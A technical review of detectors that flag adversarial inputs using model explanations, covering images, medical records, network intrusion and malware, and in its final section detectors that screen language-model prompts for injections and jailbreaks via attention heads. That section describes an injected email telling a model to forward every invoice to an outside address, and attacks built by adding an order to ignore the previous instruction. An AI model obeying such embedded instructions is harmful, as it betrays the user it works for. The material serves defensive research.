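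In *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, Ko and Lim (2021) built such a detector for MNIST. Instead of SHAP values, they used gradient maps computed only for the predicted class. Each map has 784 numbers, one per pixel, which the autoencoder compresses to 64. Explanations differ between digits, so they trained a separate autoencoder and set a separate threshold for each digit. An altered 4 that the classifier reads as a 9 goes to the autoencoder for 9, and passes only if its map resembles those of real 9s.

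With ε = 0.1, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the AUC averaged 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. Halving ε left both above 0.95. Training used no adversarial inputs, and the same ten autoencoders were used for every attack. The only assumption is that a future attack will push the gradient map outside the normal range for the image's new label. MNIST is an easy test, though, because every image shows a centred digit on a plain background, so ordinary maps can vary only a little. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) takes the same approach with SHAP values of network traffic.

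### Measuring how widely the attributions spread

A detector can also reduce the whole explanation to one number. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used leave-one-out attributions, where a feature's attribution is the fall in the predicted class's probability when that feature alone is set to zero:

φᵢ = f(x)_c − f(x with feature i removed)_c

Yang and colleagues noticed that these attributions vary more across the pixels of an adversarial image than across those of an ordinary one. They measure this spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If most pixels barely affect a decision, the gap is close to zero. They conjecture that attacks move an image into an unstable region of the model, where removing any one of many pixels would shift the probability.

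Setting a threshold on this range requires only ordinary images, but the threshold fails when an attack continues past the decision boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Yang and colleagues responded by also measuring how much each pixel affects neurons in the middle layers, which they expected to remain uncertain even when the output is confident. This adds no classifier runs, because each run computes those neurons anyway. However, the method already takes 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image, one for each colour value removed.

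The improved detector, ML-LOO, combines the ranges for different neurons using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the regression on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 ordinary images, so the detector is supervised. To see whether it could handle new attacks, they trained it on images from the Carlini and Wagner attack and tested it on images from five others.

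| Attack in the test | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.994 | 97% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.992 | 96% | 72% |
| JSMA | 0.984 | 91% | 45% |
| PGD | 0.879 | 48% | 21% |
| FGSM | 0.796 | 14% | 4% |

Like DeepFool and the attack used in training, Boundary Attack looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, and JSMA tries to change as few pixels as possible. PGD and FGSM instead work within a fixed L∞ limit and may push an image well past the decision boundary. So the detector works against new attacks that, like the training attack, try to minimise the change, but it loses most of its usefulness against the others. The FGSM results also show that AUC can mislead. A rival detector's AUC of 0.730 was lower than ML-LOO's, but it caught 22% of the FGSM images at a 5% false positive rate, while ML-LOO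 caught 14%.

Mixing weak and strong attacks makes detection even harder. Yang and colleagues varied how confident the Carlini and Wagner attack had to make the classifier. Even with these attacked images in its training data, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.840 and caught 25% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The three rival detectors caught at most 4%.

The simple, unsupervised version did poorly in later tests. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) applied the interquartile range to attributions from Integrated Gradients. Averaged over several attacks, the AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, where 0.5 is chance. Yang and colleagues had already found Integrated Gradients less effective than leave-one-out attributions, and many of the attacks in the new test used large perturbations, which this statistic handles badly. The result is evidence against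 using a single threshold on the spread, but it has less bearing on the supervised version, which uses middle layers.

Bhusal and colleagues' own detector, PASA, adds random noise to the input and measures how far the explanation moves. With x′ as the noisy copy, Z as the class scores before conversion to probabilities, and IG as the attributions, it computes

δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁ and δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁

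where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The average AUC was 0.83 on MNIST, and 0.80 and 0.93 for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. MagNet, an older detector that reconstructs the images themselves and uses no explanations, averaged 0.94, 0.79 and 0.79 in the same test. Explanations thus helped a great deal with one classifier, made almost no difference with another and did worse on MNIST.

Bhusal and colleagues describe PASA as unsupervised because its thresholds come from ordinary inputs. Yet they chose the amount of noise by trying several values on adversarial images and keeping the best. The effect of the noise also depends on the data. It changed the outputs for adversarial images more than for ordinary ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10. Anyone building this detector for a new kind of data therefore needs some adversarial inputs to find out which side of the threshold indicates an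 attack.

This kind of tuning can make a detector look better than it will be in use. Ma and Ye (2025) found in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* that the results of Attacks Meet Interpretability, a 2018 detector for face recognition, depended on one hyperparameter, the operating system and the software framework.

### Supervised and unsupervised detectors on the same data

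These studies used different data and attacks, so their scores don't show which approach is better. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, tested both approaches on the same SHAP values. One of their classifiers detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and they attacked it with PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W). Two others predict death and high blood pressure from patient records in the MIMIC-III and Henan-Renmin collections. They attacked these with LAVA, which was designed for medical records.

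SHAP-MLP and SHAP-Conv are supervised neural networks. SHAP-AE is an autoencoder trained on ordinary SHAP values, and SHAP-VAE is a variational autoencoder, which also learns a probability distribution over the compressed numbers. The table gives the percentage of inputs each detector classified correctly. In the X-ray tests, half the images were altered, so guessing gives 50%. "New" means the detector had been trained on the other X-ray attack.

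| Detector | C&W, known | PGD, known | C&W, new | PGD, new | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 100 | 99 | 58 | 46 | 77 | 81 |
| SHAP-Conv | 100 | 100 | 55 | 65 | – | – |
| SHAP-AE | 79 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 65 | 53 |
| SHAP-VAE | 85 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 66 | 53 |
| ML-LOO | 71 | 78 | 71 | 71 | – | – |

On X-rays, the supervised detectors were almost perfect against the attack they were trained on but close to guessing against the other. The autoencoders made many more mistakes on known attacks, but they did as well on new attacks as on known ones. They were not wholly unsupervised, since Watson and Al Moubayed trained a support vector machine on both ordinary and adversarial examples to decide which reconstruction errors were too large. With a single error value per image, the support vector machine does little more than set a threshold, and a threshold set on one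 attack evidently worked for the other.

The most likely reason Fidel and colleagues' supervised detector did so well on attacks it had never seen is the variety of its training data. A detector trained only on PGD can learn quirks of PGD, whereas one trained on a dozen attacks has to find something they share, and any new attack is likely to closely resemble one of them. The two studies also used different explanations, since Fidel and colleagues explained inner neurons and Watson and Al Moubayed explained pixels. Nobody has separated the two effects by training the X-ray detectors on a broad collection of attacks.

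The autoencoders did worse on patient records. On Henan-Renmin, both scored 53%, while the supervised detector reached 81%. Watson and Al Moubayed say that LAVA disturbs the SHAP values less than PGD does because it uses the model's sensitivity to choose its changes. The test may also understate how well all the detectors work. The classifiers still gave the right answer for 43% and 44% of the altered records, and Watson and Al Moubayed seem to have kept these failed attacks in the adversarial set.

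The Henan-Renmin records, with 62 features per patient, resemble network flows more than any of the image data does. If the pattern holds for network traffic, an unsupervised detector may miss attacks that make a few well-chosen changes, and a supervised detector will need examples of those attacks. An operator could run both and raise an alarm when either one does, but would then get most of the false alarms from both.

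### If the attacker knows about the detector

Fidel and colleagues left attacks adapted to their detector to future work, noting that these are not trivial because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. Without gradients, an attacker cannot easily work out which change to the input would make the signature look normal. This offers little protection with their CIFAR-10 classifier, whose 64 neurons feed a single linear layer. The SHAP values for its class scores are therefore just shifted and rescaled activations, which an attacker can differentiate with ordinary software.

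Ko and Lim, Yang and colleagues, Huber and colleagues, and Watson and Al Moubayed report no such test either. Watson and Al Moubayed suggested one in which PGD would both fool the classifier and minimise the change in SHAP values. Bhusal and colleagues did attack PASA using knowledge of how it works, and they describe its performance as competitive.

The closest recent evidence comes from detectors that monitor activations. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors with a version of PGD designed to both fool the classifier and lower the detector's suspicion score. One detector is a logistic regression on activations. Another, the diagonal Mahalanobis detector, measures the distance from typical activations, much like the formula for d above. A third flags images when the classifier's confidence is low. The attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table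 gives the share of successful adversarial images that each detector missed while wrongly flagging about 5% of ordinary images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Distance from typical activations | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
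| Classifier's confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC of the logistic regression fell to 0.03, far below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the detector rated adversarial images as more normal than real ones. Fidel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector would probably fail the same way, because its SHAP signatures carry little or no information beyond the activations, but nobody has run this attack on it. Detectors that use input attributions are harder to judge from this result because their explanations depend on the whole network.

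The verifier in the last row is Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own design. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and they train it to give the true labels to images that fool the classifier and are also meant to fool the verifier's current version. In use, the classifier picks a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. The system runs each model once per image and doesn't use explanations.

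During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also pushed the adversarial images to imitate the activation patterns of their target class, hoping that harder examples would produce a better verifier. This slightly weakened detection. Without this step, the share of adversarial images that escaped detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier became less accurate on ordinary images. Training against the attacker mattered much more. In a separate comparison, removing it raised the share that escaped from 53.8% to 99.8%.

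Even so, more than half of the successful attacks got past the verifier. It had been trained only on L∞ attacks, and when tested on a Carlini and Wagner attack with an L2 limit, it missed 95.6% of the successful images on CIFAR-10 and 37.6% on STL-10. A builder could train an explanation-based detector against adaptive attacks in the same way, but would have to compute explanations for every attempted attack. This training would probably help most against the kinds of attack it included.

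*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It applies to classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the features. Suppose an attacker changes the predicted label by altering at most T features. The method computes a number r such that at least r of the altered features must be among the e features with the highest attributions. This holds whatever changes the attacker makes, even if the attacker knows the method. But every input has e top features, altered or not, so the guarantee cannot by itself detect an attack. It helps an analyst who already suspects an attack find the altered features.

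## Detectors for network intrusion and malware, and the cost of false alarms

Nearly all traffic on a real network is unaltered, but most published tests of explanation-based detectors contain a large share of adversarial inputs, often half. A detector can therefore do very well in a test and still overwhelm its operator with false alarms. The tests on network traffic also have their own design problems.

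### SHAP fingerprints of device traffic

The most complete test on network traffic is *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, by Sharma, Xue and colleagues. They used CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset recorded on a test network of 105 connected devices under 33 different attacks. A neural network classifies each flow as harmless or malicious from 39 features. Deep SHAP gives each feature an attribution, using unaltered training flows as the background. The 39 attributions form the flow's fingerprint.

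An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the fingerprints of unaltered flows. For a fingerprint z with reconstruction ẑ, the detector computes the error

s = ‖z − ẑ‖²

and flags the flow if s is above 0.02. The researchers took this threshold from the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation flows.

They tested the detector on 10,000 unaltered flows and on 10,000 adversarial flows from each of three attacks. They compared it with a model they describe as adversarially trained, meaning its training included adversarial inputs, in this case from FGSM.

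| | SHAP detector | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 10,000 unaltered flows) | 45 | 265 |
| Missed, FGSM (of 10,000) | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed, PGD (of 10,000) | 0 | 790 |
| Missed, DeepFool (of 10,000) | 96 | 3,351 |

The SHAP detector's AUC was above 0.998 for all three attacks. However, it is unclear what baseline it outperformed, because the paper also states that both models were autoencoders trained only on unaltered data. The paper doesn't report a comparison with an autoencoder trained on the 39 raw features, which would have been more useful because it would show whether computing SHAP values helps at all.

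Sharma and colleagues also ranked the features by SHAP value before and after the attacks.

| Feature | Rank, unaltered | Rank, FGSM | Rank, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACK flag | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Total size | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Average size | 22 | 6 | 11 |
| Inter-arrival time | 33 | 2 | 4 |
| Telnet | 37 | 33 | 10 |

Inter-arrival time, the gap between packets, rose from 33rd to 2nd in the feature ranking under FGSM. Its importance score rose from 0.001 to 0.497, where the top feature scores 1. This may be because the gap hardly varies in unaltered traffic. A feature that stays close to its average gets an attribution near zero, even if changing it would strongly affect the classifier's output. FGSM changes every feature, including those that normally hardly vary. If this is what happened, a simple range check on inter-arrival times would have caught many of these flows without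 model explanations.

The paper's table gives identical values for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the two attacks change features differently and the detector missed different numbers of flows from each. The jump to 2nd place is therefore a result for only one of them, though PGD also moved the feature up to 4th.

### What the fingerprint detector may have learned

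All three attacks were oblivious and changed only the feature values. The researchers don't describe turning the results back into traffic that a device could send. Telnet's rise under PGD suggests that the attack altered the feature recording whether a flow uses the Telnet protocol. A sender can't make a connection slightly more like Telnet, because it either uses the protocol or doesn't. The detector may therefore be partly recognising impossible flows, which a real attacker would have to avoid.

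The paper gives neither the attack limit ε nor the classifier's accuracy under attack. A large ε would make detection easy, and if many of the altered flows failed to fool the classifier, catching them was worth little. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of adversarial flows that the detector missed, so it doesn't measure end-to-end attack success.

A more serious problem is that the paper defines the fingerprints as the SHAP vectors of flows whose true label is malicious. An operator knows only the classifier's verdict, and an evasive flow is by definition one classified as harmless. Running the detector only on flows classified as malicious would therefore miss every successful evasion. The operator could run it on every flow, but the autoencoder wasn't trained on fingerprints of harmless flows and might flag a great many of them. Under this definition, the measured false positive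 rate of 0.45% would apply to ordinary malicious flows, and the rate for harmless traffic is unknown.

This choice also allows a much simpler explanation of the results. The detector may have learned little more than whether the classifier still labels a flow malicious. SHAP values add up to the classifier's score minus a base value. Suppose the base value is 0.5 and an ordinary malicious flow scores 0.98, so its SHAP values sum to 0.48. An attack that lowers the score to 0.2 changes the sum to −0.3. An autoencoder trained only on SHAP values with sums near 0.48 will probably reconstruct the attacked flow's values badly, whatever they are individually. If every flow in the test is malicious, flagging whatever the classifier labels harmless catches all successful evasions, and the only false alarms are malicious flows that the classifier misses even without an attack.

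The misses fit this account. The detector missed no flows from PGD, which usually pushes the score furthest, and it missed the most from DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary. This is only weak support, because smaller changes are also harder to detect for other reasons. A better test would train the autoencoder on flows that the classifier labels harmless, then measure how well it separates the truly harmless flows from evasive ones.

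### Detectors that start from normal traffic

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Using Explainable AI* (2021) describes an older design, from Seoul National University of Science and Technology, that avoids the labelling problem. The classifier is a support vector machine. The first phase collects LIME explanations of normal traffic records, and the second analyses the classifier's decisions against them, so a flow classified as normal is compared with flows that really are normal. The weakness is that LIME explanations often vary between runs.

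*Explainable AI and Random Forest Based Reliable Intrusion Detection System* instead uses a global explanation, which describes how a model uses its features across all inputs.

Güvenç Paltun, Fuladi and El Malki (2025), researchers at Ericsson, applied the idea to mobile networks in *Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They studied signalling storms, in which a malicious phone floods a base station with connection requests and never completes them. Their simulated base station could hold 16 reservations and kept each for about 2.7 seconds. One phone sending 132 messages a second blocked it in roughly 157 milliseconds.

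The intrusion detector is an autoencoder trained on five features of normal signalling. The second check records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature's SHAP values in the training data, and accepts an input only if every SHAP value φⱼ satisfies

μⱼ − λσⱼ ≤ φⱼ ≤ μⱼ + λσⱼ

where λ sets how strict the check is. In the experiment, the researchers estimated the normal distribution of the SHAP values with a smoothed curve and set the cut-off by a similar standard score. An earlier system by two of them, *Introspective Intrusion Detection System Through Explainable AI* (2024), had combined explanations with a defence against denial-of-service attacks, but needed many more features.

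They attacked the autoencoder with the basic iterative method, and compared SHAP with LIME and with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's results suffer when one feature's values are shuffled. The paper reports only percentages, but all of them match a test of 189 inputs, 45 of them malicious, which gives these counts:

| Check | Malicious inputs caught (of 45) | False alarms (of 144) | Accuracy |
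|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| Permutation importance | 21 | 12 | 81.0% |
| LIME | 30 | 17 | 83.1% |
| SHAP | 45 | 14 | 92.6% |

The check, using SHAP, caught every malicious input, all of which had escaped without it. However, the attack was oblivious, and 45 inputs are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Even if the true miss rate were 6%, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no misses. The false positive rate was 9.7% (14 of 144).

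The rule also can't separate adversarial inputs from ordinary attacks, because both differ from normal traffic. It works more like a second intrusion detector than a detector of altered inputs. That could still be useful, but the rule should then be compared with the same range check on the five raw features, which the paper doesn't do.

### Explanation drift in recurrent networks

*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) tested two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a simpler relative, the GRU. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Each input was a window of five flows in time order, and the network assigned the last flow to one of ten classes, nine for kinds of attack and one for normal traffic.

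The LSTM and the GRU each classified about 96% of unaltered windows correctly. Under FGSM with ε = 0.1 on standardised features, accuracy fell to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU. PGD with the same ε reduced it to 33% and 35%, respectively.

The researchers then measured how far each attack moved the SHAP values. With n attributions per window, x as the original window and x′ as the altered one, the drift is

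D = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|

They also counted how many of the top features stayed the same. One detector flags a window if the drift is too high or this overlap is too low. Another applies logistic regression to six measures of change, including the average drift and the largest single shift.

| Test | Detector | LSTM (AUC) | GRU (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 windows, Kernel SHAP | Fixed rule | 0.815 | 0.752 |
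| 100 windows, Kernel SHAP | Logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| 2,000 windows, gradient-based SHAP | Fixed rule | 0.705 | 0.732 |

Maseno and colleagues treat the larger test as more credible, and say drift should be used as a supporting signal rather than a complete defence.

Even this is generous, because D requires the original window, which an operator doesn't have. A system could instead use the average explanation of recent windows between the same two machines. But this would add the normal variation between windows to the drift, and nobody has measured how much signal would remain.

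The labels are another problem, because the "normal" windows in the 100-window test had also been attacked. A window was labelled adversarial if the attack changed the network's prediction, and normal if it did not. The larger test appears to use the same labels. Its reported accuracy, recall and specificity imply that 37% of the LSTM's windows and 47% of the GRU's were labelled adversarial, which matches the shares of predictions that FGSM changed (37.4% and 47.0%).

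The detectors were therefore separating successful attacks from failed ones, which anyone with both versions of a window could do perfectly by comparing the two predictions. Because the negatives were failed attacks, the specificity of about 85% does not measure how often the detector would flag unmodified traffic.

### Malware and the evenness of attributions

Explanation-based detectors built for malware are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection, gives one example of spotting adversarial inputs from explanations, a detector that uses SHAP signatures from a network's internal layers. This matches the design that Fidel and colleagues tested on images.

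There is better evidence on a related question, whether explanations reveal which malware would be easy to disguise. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) started from the idea that a classifier is easier to fool if it relies on a few features. Their classifiers used more than a million yes-or-no features of Android apps. The simulated attacker only added features, such as unused permissions, because removing features could break the malware.

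Suppose a linear classifier gives an app a score of 1.5 and calls anything at or above zero malware. If the most benign-looking features each have a weight of −0.8, an attacker can evade it by adding two of them. If training caps the size of every weight at 0.2, the attacker must add eight. The cap also spreads the attributions more evenly, since no single feature can dominate.

To measure evenness, the researchers sorted the m largest attributions by absolute size and calculated F(k), the share of the total that belongs to the top k. They then computed

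E = 2/(m − 1) × [m − ΣF(k)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to m. E is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and 1 if all features have equal amounts. Four attributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give E = 0.67, while 0.97 and three of 0.01 give 0.04.

They compared this with each app's robustness, averaged over attacks that added different numbers of features. The table gives the correlations for attributions computed with Integrated Gradients. The Drebin apps date from 2010 to 2012 and the Tesseract apps from 2014 to 2016.

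| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| The same with capped weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Evenness correlated strongly with robustness for the nonlinear classifier, but only weakly for most of the linear ones on the newer apps. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation. Plain gradients were not useful, because in a linear classifier they are the same for every app, and for the nonlinear one the correlation was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract.

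For example, one malicious app came from a family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The ten most important features each held between 3.5% and 10.4% of the attribution in the nonlinear classifier, but between 3.39% and 3.51% in the classifier with capped weights. An attacker had to add 31 features to get the app past the capped classifier.

Evenness helps a defender choose a classifier without simulating attacks on every candidate, but it doesn't show whether a particular file has been altered. Melis and colleagues limit their conclusion to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features, which excludes most network traffic and many Windows malware detectors.

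A malware detector will need to consider attributions together. Mohseni and colleagues measured how groups of features depend on one another in three collections of Windows files. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, byte counts, readable text and randomness rose and fell together. In EMBER-2024, the strongest links were between headers, imported functions, digital signatures and the file's internal directories. These groups carried information mainly in combination. An autoencoder trained on one collection might therefore not suit another.

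### Setting the threshold

For a detector trained on unaltered inputs, researchers usually score a separate set of unaltered inputs and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of ordinary traffic should trigger an alarm. Sharma and colleagues should therefore have seen around 100 false alarms in 10,000 flows, give or take 10 or so, but they saw 45. Rounding the threshold to 0.02 might explain the gap, or the validation flows may have differed from the test flows. Either way, the percentile alone didn't predict the false positive rate within a factor of two, even on data from one test network.

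Setting a threshold for a very low false positive rate requires a lot of validation data. With 10,000 flows, the 99th percentile depends on the 100 highest errors, but the 99.99th depends on the single highest, so one unusual flow can move it a long way.

Sharma and colleagues also mention setting the threshold two or three standard deviations above the mean error. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, in which only 0.13% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean. But reconstruction errors are sums of squares, so they can't fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. If they followed an exponential distribution, 1.8% would exceed the three-standard-deviation threshold, about 14 times as many.

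Rules that check each attribution separately also have more chances of a false alarm as the number of features grows. With λ = 2 in Ericsson's formula, a normally distributed attribution falls outside its range 4.6% of the time. If the five attributions were independent, 21% of ordinary inputs would have at least one outside its range. With the 39 features of CIC-IoT2023, 84% would. Keeping this share at 1% would require λ of about 3.1 for five features and 3.7 for 39. Real attributions are correlated, which reduces the problem, so it is better to set λ by counting false alarms on real traffic than to take it from the formula.

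### Base rates

When attacks are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.45% can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day and 100 of them are adversarial. A detector with Sharma and colleagues' error rates would catch about 99 of the 100, but it would also flag 0.45% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 45,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 455 would be real.

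In general, if π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

More than 99% of alarms were real in the published test, where π was one half. The detector is just as good in this example, but π is 0.00001, so only 0.2% of alarms are real.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the false positive rate.

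| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% (as in Ericsson's test) | 970,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% (the 99th percentile) | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.45% (as in Sharma and colleagues' test) | 45,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. None of the traffic studies reports a detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% or below, and that detection rate can't be worked out from their AUCs.

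Tests of this size are too small to establish such rates. If a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 flows, its true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 3,000 false alarms a day on this network. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 unaltered flows with no false alarms.

The burden of false alarms depends on the size of the network. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, 45,000 alarms take 3,750 hours, or a day's work for about 470 people. A small office with 10,000 flows a day would get 45 alarms, which one person could check in half a day. But the office might go months without an adversarial flow, and staff who see only false alarms tend to stop checking them.

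Counting flags per device could help. If the 10 million flows come evenly from 1,000 devices, each device sends 10,000 flows and gets about 45 false flags a day. If false flags were independent, this number would rarely exceed 70. An attacker who sends all 100 adversarial flows from one device would raise its count to about 144, well above that. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the flows over many devices or many days. False flags also tend to cluster, because one unusual program produces many similar flows.

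### When normal traffic changes

A threshold set on last month's traffic works only as long as traffic stays the same. New devices, software updates and busy periods produce explanations the detector hasn't seen. If an update changes 2% of 10 million daily flows and a tenth of those now exceed the threshold, the operator gets 20,000 extra alarms a day.

Signalling storms are a good example, because a crowd of legitimate phones can look like an attack. When a phone connects, the base station sends it a message called Msg4, and the phone replies with Msg5. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues explain that the number of Msg5 replies falls both during an attack, when the malicious phone ignores the Msg4 it receives, and when the network is overloaded, because some phones never receive Msg4. The operator has to tell the two apart to know whether to block a device or manage capacity. The paper's features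 are meant to distinguish them, but the experiment had one malicious phone and no legitimate ones, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a real crowd would cause.

The other studies don't measure this problem either. Sharma and colleagues took their training and test flows from the same 15 files of one dataset. Maseno and colleagues split their windows at random, although neighbouring windows share four of their five flows. Many test windows therefore have a near-copy in the training data, which may have inflated the 96% accuracy. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic would avoid this and would also show how quickly false alarms increase.

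The obvious remedy is to keep updating the threshold or the autoencoder. Sharma and colleagues list continual learning as future work and describe a 2025 system by Hewa and colleagues for 6G networks, which uses a statistical test to detect changes in traffic, and feature importance to decide what to retrain. But recent traffic may already contain adversarial flows, which the detector would learn to treat as normal. An attacker could also send many odd but harmless flows until the threshold rises. An operator can reduce these risks by holding back flagged flows until someone has checked a sample, and by testing the detector on a fixed set of old traffic to see whether it has become more permissive.

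### What to do with a flag

Ericsson's system automatically changes an input's label if its explanation is abnormal. In the test, this raised accuracy from 76.2% to 92.6% because it corrected 45 wrong labels and made 14 correct labels wrong. But nearly a quarter of the test inputs were malicious. At the same error rates, automatic relabelling reduces wrong labels only if more than about 9% of inputs are evasive attacks. On the network with 100 adversarial flows in 10 million, it would correct 100 labels and make about 970,000 correct labels wrong.

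With the lower error rates in Sharma and colleagues' test, blocking every flagged flow makes sense if letting one adversarial flow through does more than about 455 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. This might be true for commands to a power station's control system, but probably isn't for ordinary web browsing.

Maseno and colleagues recommend using flags to decide which inputs to escalate for closer inspection. This suits a weak signal because the system could first save the full packets or run a slower second classifier, and involve an analyst only if other evidence supports the flag. If a second check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless flows, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, the 45,000 false alarms would fall to 450. Two checks that use the same features are likely to share some mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller. The second check would also miss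 some adversarial flows.

Explanations may also help the analyst who receives the alarm. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applies SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients to a neural network that classifies alerts. *HiFi-XAI* presents a framework that uses a language model to explain intrusion alerts, on the grounds that analysts need a readable account of the attack as well as a list of feature importances. For an adversarial input, the attributions explain why the classifier called the flow harmless, but the analyst needs to know why that verdict may be wrong. A more useful alert would show how the explanation differs from those of similar harmless flows. For example, it could show that inter-arrival time normally has almost no influence but ranks second for this flow.

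## Screening prompts to language models by attention, gradients and internal features

An attacker can steer a language model by writing instructions instead of making small changes to feature values. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox when one email contains an order to forward every invoice to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the model obeys. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually written by the user, meant to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

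Neither attack has to stay within a small distance ε of an ordinary input, because the attacker can add whole paragraphs. Attacks are also hard to detect from the text alone, because harmless text can look very similar. Work emails often contain instructions, and security staff routinely ask about break-ins. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of an attack in how the model processes the text.

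### Attention moving off the instruction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and draws most information from those with the largest weights. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that certain heads shift weight away from the user's instruction when the prompt contains injected text.

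They look at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. For each head, they add up the weights αᵢ that fall on the tokens of the instruction I:

A(I) = Σ αᵢ, for every token i in I

Most heads show no useful shift. To find those that do, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple order to ignore the previous instruction. They keep a head if

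μ_N − kσ_N > μ_A + kσ_A

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of A(I), N stands for the normal sentences, A for the attacked ones, and k is 4. A head with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04 on normal text, and 0.20 and 0.05 under attack, just passes (0.44 against 0.40). In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3% of heads pass, or roughly three of 1,024. The detector averages A(I) over these heads and flags the input if the average, the focus score, is too low.

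Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection from the company deepset, but they report no false positive rates. Both collections consist of short, single texts, whereas many current models work as agents, which call tools and read long files, messages and records.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, re-tested the method on the same five models with three collections of attacks on agents. They also built a variant, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each the weight

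w = (μ_A − μ_N) / (σ_A² + σ_N²)

apart from a small correction for stability. The table shows average AUCs, first with both methods fitted to artificial sentences like those above, then with both fitted to examples from the collection in the test.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, artificial | AttnDA, artificial | Attention Tracker, same collection | AttnDA, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
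| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

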